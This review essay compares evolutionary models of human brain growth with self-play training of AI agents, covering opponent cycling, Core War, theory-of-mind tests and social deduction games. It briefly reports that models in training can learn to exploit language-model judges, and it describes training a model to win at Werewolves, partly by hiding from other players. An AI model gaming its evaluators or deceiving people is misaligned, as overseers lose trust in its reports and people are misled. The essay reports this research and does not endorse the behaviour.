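In the simplest version of Markov and Markov's own simulation, a single group of 450–500 animals could learn only useless habits and tricks for taking a larger share of the food. Brains grew at first, even though the tricks produced no extra food, but later shrank. As the tricks became simpler, animals no longer lived long enough to learn enough of them to fill a large memory, and children with unused memory still took more resources to raise. The animals' tricks became more effective overall even while their brains were shrinking.

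When Markov and Markov divided the population into competing groups, brain size increased less. Tricks for cheating companions don't help a group compete with its neighbors, and larger brains slow the group's reproduction. Competition between groups can therefore hinder a Machiavellian arms race unless the animals also learn skills that help their group.

### Networks that pay for each node

Gavrilets and Vose assumed that males with more tricks win. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (2012), McNally, Brown and Jackson instead let the value of intelligence emerge from the games their simulated animals played.

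Each player is a small neural network that repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with a partner or defect. It receives both players' payoffs from the previous round, and can have up to ten nodes for computation and ten for memory. Mutations add or remove nodes. A network with no nodes makes the same move every time. Larger networks have a fitness penalty, so they should spread only if their better decisions add more fitness than the penalty removes.

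McNally and colleagues used two games:

| | Both cooperate | Both defect | One defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 each | 2 each | 7 for the defector, 1 for the cooperator |
| Snowdrift game | 5 each | 1 each | 8 for the defector, 2 for the cooperator |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player always does better by defecting. In the snowdrift game, a player does better by cooperating if the other defects, so some cooperation survives even without repeated rounds. The simulations ran each game ten times for 50,000 generations, with 50 players that all played each other.

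Selection for larger networks was strongest while cooperation was taking hold. If everyone defects, a network with no nodes can defect too and avoid the penalty for extra nodes. If almost everyone cooperates, a network that always cooperates does well too. Extra nodes are most useful in between, when a player gains by cooperating with some partners and not others. Cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Players that responded to their partners' behavior helped it spread, simple cooperators then became common, and defectors and more devious players exploited them.

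Clever strategies could also select for cleverer ones. Some networks cooperated at first and then switched to defecting, while others could recognize a constant defector and stop cooperating with it. In the prisoner's dilemma, if at least half of all moves were cooperative, selection for larger networks was stronger when more players used strategies like tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move (rank correlation 0.55). When cooperation was rarer, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.09), because these players had few partners who would cooperate.

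This is better evidence for a Machiavellian arms race than a model that assumes one, and it suggests that the race needs some cooperation to start. McNally and colleagues add that close relatives may cooperate unconditionally and so need less intelligence, which would fit the small brains of social mole-rats. But their networks could have no more than 20 of these nodes, and the penalty did not come from measurements of real brains, so the model shows when selection favors more intelligence but not how much it would eventually produce.

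### Teamwork against nature and against other groups

In *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, Gavrilets (2015) asked what kind of teamwork would select for the ability to collaborate. In the model, if *n* group members each make an effort *x*, their combined effort is *n*^*α* × *x*, where *α* is their collaborative ability. If eight members each make one unit of effort, their combined effort is 2.8 units when *α* is 0.5 and 22.6 when it is 1.5.

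When a group faces nature, for example by driving off a predator, its combined effort has to be large enough for the task. If members initially do almost nothing, better coordination barely helps, and selection works against collaborative ability. When groups compete with each other, only relative effort matters, so a small improvement is useful even if everyone contributes little. Collaborative ability can then evolve if each unit reduces fitness by less than ln(*n*)/(*n* − 1), which is about 30% for a group of eight. In simulations with groups of this size, collaborative ability rose when the reduction was 20% but stayed low when the reduction was 40%.

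Gavrilets concludes that collaborative ability probably evolved first through conflict between groups, and that people later used it against nature. This supports Alexander's account of human evolution. However, collaborative ability is not the same as brain size, and the model does not account for whether the animals could get enough food to support a larger brain.

### Brains that have to be fed

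*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) models how a female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A kilogram of brain takes about ten times as much energy to maintain as a kilogram of the rest of the body. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, which help her obtain more energy. Natural selection determines how she divides her growth between these tissues at each age.

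She can face four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against a rival, or with a partner against two rivals. In González-Forero and Gardner's formula, her chance of success is

*c* / (*c* + *d*)

where *c* is her competence, including any contribution from a partner, and *d* is the difficulty of the challenge. Nature's difficulty is fixed, but a rival's competence sets the difficulty of a contest.

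The table applies this formula with the settings that produced human-sized brains, leaving out help from the female's mother. The model measures skill in terabytes, and the partner and the rival each have 4.

| Her skill | Alone against nature | With a partner against nature | Alone against a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 74% | 83% | 23% |
| 3 terabytes | 84% | 87% | 35% |
| 4 terabytes | 91% | 91% | 50% |

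Going from 2 to 4 terabytes raises a female's success by 27 percentage points against her rival, but only 16 against nature. This can start an arms race. But once all females have 4 terabytes, each again wins half her contests, and they all have larger brains to feed. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, explains the model's results in the same way.

When she cooperates with a skilled partner, the same increase in skill raises her success by only 8 points, so she can save energy by growing a smaller brain and relying on her partner's.

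González-Forero and Gardner tried many mixtures of challenges and looked for the one whose results best matched modern women. In the best match, individuals faced nature alone in 60% of challenges and with a partner in 30%, while 10% were competition between groups and almost none were competition between individuals. This mixture produced an adult brain of 1.28 kg. When individuals faced nature alone in every challenge, brains grew larger, to roughly Neanderthal size, so cooperation made them smaller.

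Human-sized brains also required slowly diminishing returns to learning, meaning that extra skill kept bringing in substantially more energy as a young female learned. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could make this possible, because skilled people can keep learning from what others know. But unlike the cultural brain model, theirs doesn't simulate people learning from each other.

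When returns diminished slowly, competition between individuals made brains larger but left too little energy for a human-sized body. In other runs, brain size cycled or an arms race ended in collapse. Obtaining energy from large-brained competitors became so difficult that females did better if they stopped investing in brains and reproduced early.

### How much the energy model rules out

This case against rivalry depends partly on how the researchers set up the model. They chose several uncertain values, including how much energy memory requires, because these matched human growth well when females faced only ecological challenges. They then kept those values fixed when they added rivals and partners. A model with rivalry might match human growth better if the researchers chose the values with rivals already included.

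González-Forero and Gardner also discarded runs that did not settle on a stable strategy. This makes sense if human brain size was close to an equilibrium, but if an arms race was still changing it, their method would have excluded the right answer.

The model treats a social contest as a comparison of skill levels. It contains no lies, broken promises or changing alliances, so a female never has to work out what anyone else believes. The psychologist David Geary, who helped develop the ecological dominance argument, questioned whether the model captures how challenging group life is and called its conclusion "likely premature" in The Scientist's *What made human brains so big*.

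### Brain growth as a by-product of fertility

The 2018 model calculated only where evolution would end, but González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, also calculated the path. He started with australopith-sized females, then gave them more ecological challenges, fewer cooperative ones and more slowly diminishing returns to learning. Their bodies and brains changed immediately because the same genes had different effects under the new conditions. After that, the average brain evolved from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg and the average body from about 30 to 50 kg.

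In this model, all females have the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, and their fertility depends only on how many mature egg follicles they have. Selection therefore acts directly on follicles and not on brains. The change in brain size at age *a* is proportional to

Σⱼ *L*(*a*, *j*) × *S*(*j*)

where *L*(*a*, *j*) is the genetic link between brain size at age *a* and follicle count at age *j*, and *S*(*j*) is the strength of selection on follicles at age *j*. If every link were zero, brain size would not evolve, just as female preferences would not in Lande's model.

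The links arise as the females develop. If food takes skill to get and learning continues to be useful, a mutation that puts more energy into a girl's brain can give her more skill and energy as an adult, and therefore more follicles. Selection for fertility then makes brains larger as well.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain a by-product in this model. Larger brains still help females get energy, and early in the simulation they indirectly increase fertility. The lack of direct selection on brains follows from the model's assumption that intelligence can't help a female survive an attack or win a mate. The simulation shows that brains can reach human size without any such direct benefit.

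The result also depends on the starting point. Under the conditions that produced human-sized brains, small-bodied ancestors could instead lose their brains almost entirely. This did not happen when all the challenges were ecological.

### Why the models disagree about rivalry

The main difference is what the winners gain. In Gavrilets and Vose's model, males' scheming changes which of them become fathers, but not how much food there is or how many young are born. A successful male can therefore gain many extra matings with only a modest drop in his chance of survival.

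In González-Forero and Gardner's model, females can win only energy, which they need to feed the brains they compete with. Equally skilled rivals succeed at most half the time, however large their brains become, so an arms race leaves them worse off. The two results are compatible. Rivalry can create strong selection for intelligence, but whether a population can sustain the resulting brains depends on its food supply and on how much the winners gain.

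Gavrilets and Vose's model leaves out the energy budget, while González-Forero and Gardner's leaves out males and contests over mates. A model that combined measurements of the energy a brain uses with competition for mates could show whether the extra matings gained by larger-brained males would be enough to support a human-sized brain. It would also need to include the energy that food sharing and help with child care provide.

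### Data that could choose between them

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose running competing models many times and keeping the ones that best explain the evidence. This is now practical for the energy model because a run that once took three or four days takes three or four minutes.

Adult brain and body sizes are not enough to test the model, because the researchers partly fitted it to those sizes. The model has 26 parameters, and they took 12 of them directly from measurements. They adjusted others by hand to match human growth, and chose values for the three that set the mixture of challenges so that the model would match adult brain and body sizes.

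Data on childhood would provide a better test, because two models can make the same predictions about adults but different ones about growth. The energy model predicts that brains reached adult size at two to three years in *Homo habilis*, seven to eight in *Homo erectus* and after 12 in modern humans. This order is plausible, and brain scans suggest that total brain volume peaks at about 12 in living people, but there is little evidence for extinct species. The model also predicts that the brain grows in spurts. Existing growth curves don't show spurts, but they are based on the assumption that growth is smooth, so researchers would need to follow individual children to test this.

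Some of the model's predictions already conflict with the fossil record. If each evolutionary step represents 11,500 years, the model's Neanderthal brains reach their final size within about 1.1 million years of a *Homo habilis*-like starting point, which is too fast. The predicted brain mass of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before settling. Better dating of brain growth would also help test Gavrilets and Vose's model, which predicts a long period of little change followed by a burst.

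Researchers could also measure how quickly people's food-getting skills improve with age and how much extra food each improvement brings. McElreath notes that few data exist on the first question. If returns to learning diminished quickly even with access to other people's knowledge, one of the energy model's conditions for a human-sized brain would not hold. Archaeological evidence is more encouraging for the model, since stone tools suggest that cumulative culture arose after *Homo erectus* first appeared and before modern humans did, roughly when the model requires returns to start diminishing more slowly.

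Genetic evidence is less decisive. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite studies linking genes involved in brain-related traits to fertility in both women and men, which fits the by-product explanation. But clever males also have more offspring in Gavrilets and Vose's model, so a link between brains and reproduction would not rule out rivalry as an explanation.

The rivalry model would have to predict brain mass in grams at each age, as the energy model does, for the two to be compared fairly. For now, researchers can use growth data and fossils to find errors in the energy model, but not to show that rivalry explains human brain size any better.

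## How self-play training differs from evolution

When individuals competed with each other in González-Forero and Gardner's model, the females' brains used so much energy that too little was left for a human-sized body. In self-play, the developer pays for the electricity and computing time an agent's network needs, and the agent gets the same reward for a win however large its network is.

Self-play differs from evolution in several other ways, some of which make self-play weaker. Competitive training could therefore succeed where a natural arms race would stall, or the reverse.

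### Bigger brains and fixed networks

Self-play training is stronger than evolution because a program has no energy budget. Food, slow growth and anatomy can all halt a social arms race among animals, whereas a program is limited by compute, the amount of calculation the developer can afford. A larger network needs more calculation for each move, so it can play fewer games on the same budget, but the developer can buy more chips.

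Self-play training also lacks the predators, hunger and disease that, according to Flinn, Geary and Ward, weaken selection for social skill in the wild. In chess, for example, the result depends almost entirely on how well each side plays. A self-play agent starts in this situation, which human ancestors approached only gradually.

Self-play has a disadvantage, however, because it normally adjusts only a network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, whereas evolution can also enlarge the brain. The developer chooses the network's size beforehand, so an arms race can end when the network has no room for a better strategy, even if the game allows one. The developer can start again with a larger network, but the competition does not produce that growth.

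Within a fixed network, learning is much faster than evolution. Mutations are random, and most of those that have an effect are harmful, whereas reinforcement learning uses the results of games to calculate which way to change each weight. Self-play also preserves what an agent has learned, because each new version starts with all the weights of the last one. A monkey's tricks disappear when it dies unless others have copied them, and copying loses information. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that cumulative culture could require copying with close to 100% fidelity. Software can be copied exactly from the beginning, although later training can still overwrite old skills.

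### Playing against a copy

A copy has one great advantage as an opponent, which is that it is exactly as good as the agent. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why this matters with the Elo model, which chess players use for their ratings. It gives the chance that agent *v* beats agent *w* as

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*))))

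where *f* is an agent's rating and *α* sets how much a difference in rating matters. Suppose *α* is 1. An agent that improves by one point against an equal opponent raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%. If it was already five points ahead, the same improvement raises its chance from 99.3% to 99.8%, which gives it almost nothing to learn from. McLean and colleagues' foxes and rabbits have the same problem when one side gets far ahead, and nothing in nature guarantees that the two sides stay level.

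A drawback of self-play is that an agent that plays only its latest copy faces a single style of play. It can do well by exploiting that copy's current habits, even if the same strategy would fail against most other opponents. A monkey, by contrast, deals with many companions at once, each with its own habits, so a trick that works on just one of them is of limited use.

Colonel Blotto, one of the games that Balduzzi and colleagues used, shows how this leads to cycling. Each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. Dividing the coins 5, 5, 0 beats 4, 3, 3 by winning the first two areas. But 4, 3, 3 beats 6, 2, 2, and 6, 2, 2 beats 5, 5, 0. An agent that always learns to beat its latest copy could cycle through these three divisions forever, beating its previous copy each time without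 getting better at Blotto.

### Separating skill from cycles

Most games contain some real skill and some cycling. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that one can split any symmetric game in which one side's gain is the other's loss into a transitive part, which depends only on the players' ratings, and a cyclic part. The result of *v* against *w* is

*φ*(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*) + *c*(*v*, *w*)

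Here *f*(*v*) is *v*'s average result against the whole population, and *c* is the part of a result that the difference in ratings doesn't explain. For each agent, *c* averages zero over all opponents, so an unexpectedly good result against one opponent must come with unexpectedly bad results against others.

Suppose a developer saves three versions of an agent and plays them against each other. Each number is the share of games the agent in that row wins minus the share it loses, so an agent that wins 70% and loses 30% scores 0.4.

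| | Against early | Against middle | Against late | Average (rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Middle version | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Late version | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

Each version easily beats the one before it, but the late version loses to the early one. The ratings show some progress, and based on them the late version should beat the middle one by 0.1 and the early one by 0.2. It actually beats the middle one by 0.4 and loses to the early one by 0.1, so the cyclic part of the result is 0.3 against the middle version and −0.3 against the early one. A developer who compared each version only with its predecessor would see an improvement of 0.4 each time, although the rating rose by only 0.1.

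Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play assumes that beating the latest version means beating the earlier ones too. That assumption holds when the cyclic part is small, but not here. The split between skill and cycles also depends on who is in the population. If the developer had deleted the early version, the other two would appear to differ only in skill, because two agents cannot form a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems simply worse may belong to a cycle nobody has fully observed.

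Such cycles may matter outside games. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the same split to the preferences used to train language models, where people might prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It proves that the split is unique for a fixed population.

### Games shaped like spinning tops

If most games were largely cyclic, self-play would rarely work. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people play for fun are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to play so badly that you lose to almost everything. It is wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter each other. It narrows again near the top because strong players have few weaknesses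 for a particular style to exploit.

At middling levels of skill, a game can have an enormous number of strategies that beat one another in a cycle. In Go, for example, two strategies could begin by identifying themselves through the order in which they place stones on their own halves of the board, which can encode about 1,000 bits. They could then consult a shared list of who should beat whom, and the listed loser could resign. A suitable list would put at least 2^1000 strategies in a single cycle. A learning program might wander among weak strategies like these, which no sensible person would consider.

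Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the shape in nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they built about 1,000 players by varying how far ahead a search program looked, including some designed to lose. All nine had roughly the predicted shape. Another game, Blotto, did not, because players have to mix more and more strategies as the level of play rises.

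This helps explain why self-play has been so successful at board games, but it also limits what one can infer from that success. People choose games partly because practice makes players better, whereas nobody chose the politics of a monkey troop for that reason, and its structure could be closer to that of Blotto.

The narrow top makes cycling easier to escape, but it also means that strong opponents have fewer new challenges to offer each other. This is one reason Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues doubt that arms races alone are enough to produce ever more capable agents.

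### Keeping old opponents

Self-play training has an advantage over evolution because a developer can save every version of an agent and bring any of them back to compete against later versions, whereas extinct rivals cannot return.

Training against saved opponents stops an agent from cycling through the same strategies. Suppose a game has several layers, each with its own versions of rock, paper and scissors, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. An agent that has to beat only its latest copy can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If it has to beat a pool containing all three, it must move up a layer, because no strategy in the same layer beats them all. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this works in general as long as the pool covers all the styles at some level of skill.

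They also tested how large the pool has to be. They started with a pool of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the pool on average, a choice meant to make the test harder. In the games people play, small pools went in cycles, but nearly all pools above a certain size reached the best strategies. That size differed between games. No pool was large enough in an artificial, purely cyclic game, while a single opponent was enough in a purely transitive one.

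Finding the right pool size in advance is hard because it would require searching the entire game. But a pool can be smaller if the agents are already good when training starts, since they begin higher up the spinning top, where it is narrower. Czarnecki and colleagues mention imitation learning, in which an agent first learns to copy other players, as one way to start higher. Learning from others may therefore make competition work better, as well as being an alternative to it.

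The choice of old opponents also matters. Balduzzi and colleagues compared several methods on Blotto and a related game. The best method found the mix of pool members that no single member could beat on average, then trained each agent in that mix only against opponents it already beat or tied. Building on each agent's strengths kept the styles distinct, whereas training rock to beat paper would just make it more like scissors. The method can also fill a pool with narrow specialists, each good at exploiting just one opponent.

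Some forgetting is harmless. Leibo and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, rediscovered several of experts' standard move sequences and later dropped some of them for new variations. The new variations were probably better. Playing an agent against its older versions is a way to check whether forgetting has made it worse.

### Predator and prey robots

Researchers ran into the problem of cycles long before modern self-play. In the 1990s, several groups evolved simple programs or robot controllers against each other, hoping to start an arms race. They could not measure progress by plotting scores over time, because the opponents were also changing.

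Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller published a solution in 1995, which was to test the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from every earlier generation. This is essentially the biologists' time-shift experiment without opponents from later generations. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano added those in 1998 in their work on predator and prey robots. In their "master tournament", the champion of each generation met the opposing champions of all generations. If progress had been steady, every champion would have beaten all earlier opponents and lost to later ones, and a chart of the results would have split neatly into two halves, but the real charts were much messier.

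Nolfi and Floreano also tried evolving robots against a "Hall of Fame" of past champions. Miconi and Channon report in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* that these robots became better at beating their own ancestors' opponents, but in some tests lost to robots that had evolved without a Hall of Fame.

Thomas Miconi later named the different kinds of progress. In the version that Simione and Nolfi (2019) use, local progress means doing better against current competitors, historical progress means doing better against ancient ones too, and global progress means doing better against competitors the lineage has never met. An agent can make local progress forever by cycling through the same strategies. Training against a pool of old opponents encourages historical progress, but the Hall of Fame robots show that it does not guarantee global progress. The phages had the same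 limitation, since they could infect more of their own hosts' descendants but none of 150 other strains.

Miconi and Channon studied these differences in simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. Two creatures started on either side of a cube, and the one that ended up closer to it won. Two populations evolved against each other's champions for 500 generations. The researchers tested every tenth champion, which reduced the full tournament from 250,000 contests to 2,500. In one run, a population settled on a single type of creature after about 120 generations and then changed only slightly. Its champion from around generation 310 could beat some opponents from generations 410 to 430 that nearly all the other sampled champions could not beat, including most of the later ones. The population had apparently found a useful ability and then lost it. To look for global progress, the researchers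 also matched creatures from separate runs.

Simione and Nolfi write that, by 2019, experiments in which competitors evolved together had not shown long-term global progress, and that the most common result was a cycle in which similar strategies kept disappearing and returning. These results are a reason not to assume that competition will automatically produce better agents. They are less informative about modern self-play, which uses far more compute and mostly symmetric games. Balduzzi and colleagues' way of splitting a game does not apply directly to predators and prey, because predators and prey have different tasks.

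### Programs that fight for a computer's memory

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) have since tested for global progress in the 1984 programming game Core War. Short programs called warriors share a computer's memory and take turns executing one instruction each. They can overwrite each other's code, and a warrior loses when all its processes have crashed. Some warriors scatter harmful instructions through memory, some copy themselves, and others search for opponents before attacking.

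A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote warriors and suggested changes to them, and the versions that did best in battle were kept. The model did not learn from the battles, so any improvement was in the warriors. Random mutation would have been much slower, because most random changes to a program break it. In this respect the process was stronger than biological evolution, in which nothing with prior knowledge of genes proposes the mutations.

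Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 fixed, human-written opponents. For 96.3% of human-written warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie. But the average evolved warrior could beat or tie only 27.9% of them, because each had mostly learned to beat the opponent it trained against.

The researchers then ran 96 arms races, each starting from a different human-written warrior. In every round, they evolved a new warrior to beat its predecessors and tested it against 317 human-written warriors that played no part in the training. Over the rounds, the new warriors could beat or tie with a growing share of these 317, and one of the best beat 80% of them. This is global progress in Miconi's sense, at least within Core War, and it came from training against opponents that the arms race itself had produced.

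Training against old opponents also reduced cycling, with 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles when each new warrior faced up to ten predecessors instead of only the latest one. Performance against unfamiliar warriors improved even when new warriors faced only the latest champion, so cycles don't necessarily prevent progress. However, the search in every round could start from the code of all earlier champions, so even these runs could draw on more than the latest champion.

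Warriors from separate runs became more alike in how well they did against each opponent, but their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The trend is weak and appears only in averages over many runs, but it suggests that different arms races tend to approach a good general strategy for Core War. If so, competition is a way of finding that strategy, and it may stop producing new challenges once the warriors get close.

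Later rounds are also less novel because each new opponent joins a growing pool. The second opponent makes up half of the opposition when it first appears, but the tenth makes up only a tenth. Keeping old opponents in the pool protects old skills. Natural populations, by contrast, face mostly current rivals and can lose defenses they no longer need.

### Rewards for more than winning

The last major difference is the goal, which probably makes self-play a weaker route to general intelligence. Evolution favors any trait that helps an animal leave descendants. A monkey that can work out what its rivals have seen may use the same ability to find food, protect its young or learn from an expert, and each use adds to the ability's value. A self-play agent usually has a single reward set by its designer, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An ability that would be useful elsewhere has no value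 in training unless it also helps the agent win.

A fixed reward has the advantage of giving the agent a clear signal after every game, while an animal's social skill is only one of many things that determine how many descendants it has. But the signal is clear because the reward leaves out most of what made intelligence useful to animals.

Rosseau and colleagues try to make the reward more like nature's by giving agents credit for the success of others with similar artificial genes. Most team games divide agents into allies and enemies, but degrees of relatedness allow for relationships in between.

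In one proposed scheme, agents receive a reward at every step for each type that still exists, in proportion to the genes they share with it. Suppose type A shares 60% of its genes with type B and 60% with type C, while B and C share only 20% with each other. An agent of type A then receives 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 per step while all three types survive, 1.6 if either B or C dies out, and 1 if both do. If food is scarce, B and C may start fighting. A would do best to make peace between them, and if that failed, it would do better to help one side win than to let them destroy each other. Such problems of alliance and betrayal cannot arise in a two-player board game.

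Rosseau and colleagues have not yet tested such schemes. In one of their simpler experiments, 64 agents belonged to eight genetic groups and could not tell their partners apart. Cooperation was more common when agents interacted mostly with their own group, as biologists would expect of animals that stay close to where they were born. The researchers plan to use a richer world in which agents gather food, fight and reproduce, though it would still offer far fewer uses for intelligence than a forest does.

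Testing whether skills learned in a contest carry over to other tasks is the most direct way to measure how much a narrow goal matters. *Digital Red Queen* tests its warriors, which can only play Core War, against new opponents in the same game. Liu and colleagues did test a language model on other tasks, but its gains in mathematics may have come mostly from knowledge it already had.

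## Whether language models inherit social intelligence from text

Before Liu and colleagues trained a language model on games, it had already been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing. If that writing reflects the social skills that people evolved, a model may pick up those skills without competing with anyone.

### Learning about minds by predicting words

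Suppose a story says that Anna left her keys in a drawer, her brother moved them to a shelf while she was out, and she came home to fetch them. A language model can better predict that she will open the drawer if it tracks where Anna thinks the keys are as well as where they really are. Similarly, a witness's next answer or the next offer in a negotiation is easier to predict after working out what the speaker wants and is hiding. Novels, court records and old emails contain many lies, some of them successful, and a model can learn from all of them with nothing at stake.

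The psychologist Michal Kosinski has argued that language models came to track beliefs as a result of learning to predict text. The cultural brain hypothesis makes this more plausible, because under it people get much of their know-how by copying others, without having to repeat the original discovery. Even Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, who favor training agents in groups, describe human cultural evolution as the process that generated the data for today's most capable models. Rivalry may have been necessary to produce human social intelligence, but if models can inherit that intelligence from text, AI developers don't have to recreate the rivalry.

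But a model needs only enough understanding to predict the words, which may not be much. People in stories usually look for things where they left them, so a model could predict that Anna will look in the drawer without representing her belief.

### Passing on culture and adding to it

In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu, Kosoy and the developmental psychologist Gopnik describe language models as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which give people access to what others have worked out. They think it is a mistake to treat the models as minds. Culture needs imitation to spread discoveries and innovation to make them, and they argue that language models supply only the imitation.

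They tested this with problems about everyday objects. In one, a person has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and can use a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid goes with coffee, but only the pot would protect the person's hand. When asked which objects go together, 42 children aged three to seven chose the associated object 88% of the time, and 30 adults did so 85%. When asked to solve the problem, the children chose the useful object 85% of the time and the adults 96%. The language models did almost as well as people on the first question but much worse on the second, where they tended to choose the lid.

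In a related study, children experimented with a machine that lit up when they put certain blocks on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered. Language models given the children's observations in words struggled to do the same.

These results are dated, because the models tested included GPT-3.5 and others from 2023 or earlier. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues make a broader argument, which depends less on test scores, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They compare a model to a market price, which summarizes what many buyers and sellers know without being an agent. They write, "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." They accept that an artificial system could in principle investigate the world and revise its beliefs as people do, but in 2025 they thought all such systems were very far from human abilities. Henry Farrell and Cosma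 Shalizi restated the view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which rejects the idea that these models are becoming agents with their own motives.

This view conflicts with the inheritance argument less than it may seem to. Gopnik and her colleagues mainly deny that models can discover things nobody has written down. A technology that summarizes human behavior could still be very good at predicting what a liar will do next.

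### Tests of belief tracking

Psychologists test belief tracking in children with stories like Anna's, called false-belief tasks. Kosinski found that an early version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of them, about the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). But psychologists have used these stories for decades, so models may have read them along with the answers. For a stricter test, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 did about as well on these as six-year-olds.

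New stories can still follow a familiar pattern, so the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed small details in the stories to reverse the right answer. In a standard version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many original stories but failed the altered ones, which suggests it was partly relying on the familiar pattern.

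More recent work tests many models or examines their internal workings. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) covers 41 models with downloadable weights. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models were more sensitive to what a character would know, but the statistics of language did not fully explain the effect in humans. Text may therefore account for much of this ability, but not all of it.

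Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied how a model gets the right answer. They compared closely matched prompts, mainly in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and traced which parts of the network affected its output. One group of components in the middle layers tracks whether a representation still matches the present state of the world, and another group in later layers retrieves the word for the answer. The researchers conclude that this mechanism is general and not specific to minds. A photograph of a room becomes out of date when someone moves the furniture, and tracking that is much the same problem as tracking a person's outdated belief.

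This is evidence that the models are not merely memorizing, but also that their success does not come entirely from a special faculty for reasoning about other minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether there are further computations specific to beliefs. A general mechanism is enough for the inheritance argument if it works in unfamiliar situations. Still, answering one question about a short story is far easier than deceiving several people who are trying to catch you.

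### Finding liars and fooling people

Persuasion and deception are harder to score than beliefs, so researchers often have another language model judge the conversation. Such judges are unreliable, and a model in training can learn to exploit them, much as El and Zou's models learned to please a simulated audience. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using games whose rules decide the winner. In Werewolves, for example, a hidden minority has to avoid detection while the majority discusses whom to vote out.

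They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate the winning play of stronger models in three such games, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded winning. They tested it on those games and on three it had never trained on. The table shows how often each model beat a larger one, Gemma-3-27B.

| Model | Practiced games | Unfamiliar games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B as released | 33% | 39% |
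| With a strategy guide written by GPT-5 | 42% | 43% |
| After imitation | 57% | 40% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 81% | 54% |
| GPT-4o as released | 58% | 58% |

Imitation alone did not help significantly with unfamiliar games, while competing did, but the benefit was fragile. When He and colleagues repeated the main training run, the model did just as well on the practiced games but won only 38% of the unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o, a much stronger model that did not have this training, did slightly better on the unfamiliar games than the best trained version of Qwen3-4B. Broad training can apparently provide about as much skill at a new social game as targeted competition gives a small model.

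Reinforcement learning raised the model's win rate on the majority side from 41% to 57% against an opponent that played no part in training. On the hidden side, its win rate against that opponent stayed at 37.5%, although it had risen from 52% to 74% against Gemma, the training opponent. The model seems to have become better at finding hidden players in general, but to have improved at hiding only from the opponent it trained against.

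He and colleagues also tried self-play, which after 40 rounds of training raised Qwen3-4B's win rate on the practiced games to about 69%, as much as training against Gemma had. With longer training, self-play was less stable and carried over less well to unfamiliar games.

### Diplomacy with and without human data

The board game Diplomacy provided an earlier comparison between learning from rivals and learning from people. Seven players each control a European power and move at the same time. A player usually needs help from others to make progress, but agreements are not binding. In the "no-press" version, the players cannot talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves.

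*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy entirely through self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. With seven players, it learned a style very different from that of programs trained on human games. A single human-trained program lost by a wide margin against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA did no better than average against six human-trained programs, scoring about a seventh of the total.

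A driver who has practiced only where people keep left is safe there but unprepared for roads where people keep right. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains why more computing power does not solve this problem for agents trained by self-play. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods converge on a strategy that will not lose on average against any opponent. Games that involve cooperation have no such guarantee. For instance, agents that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

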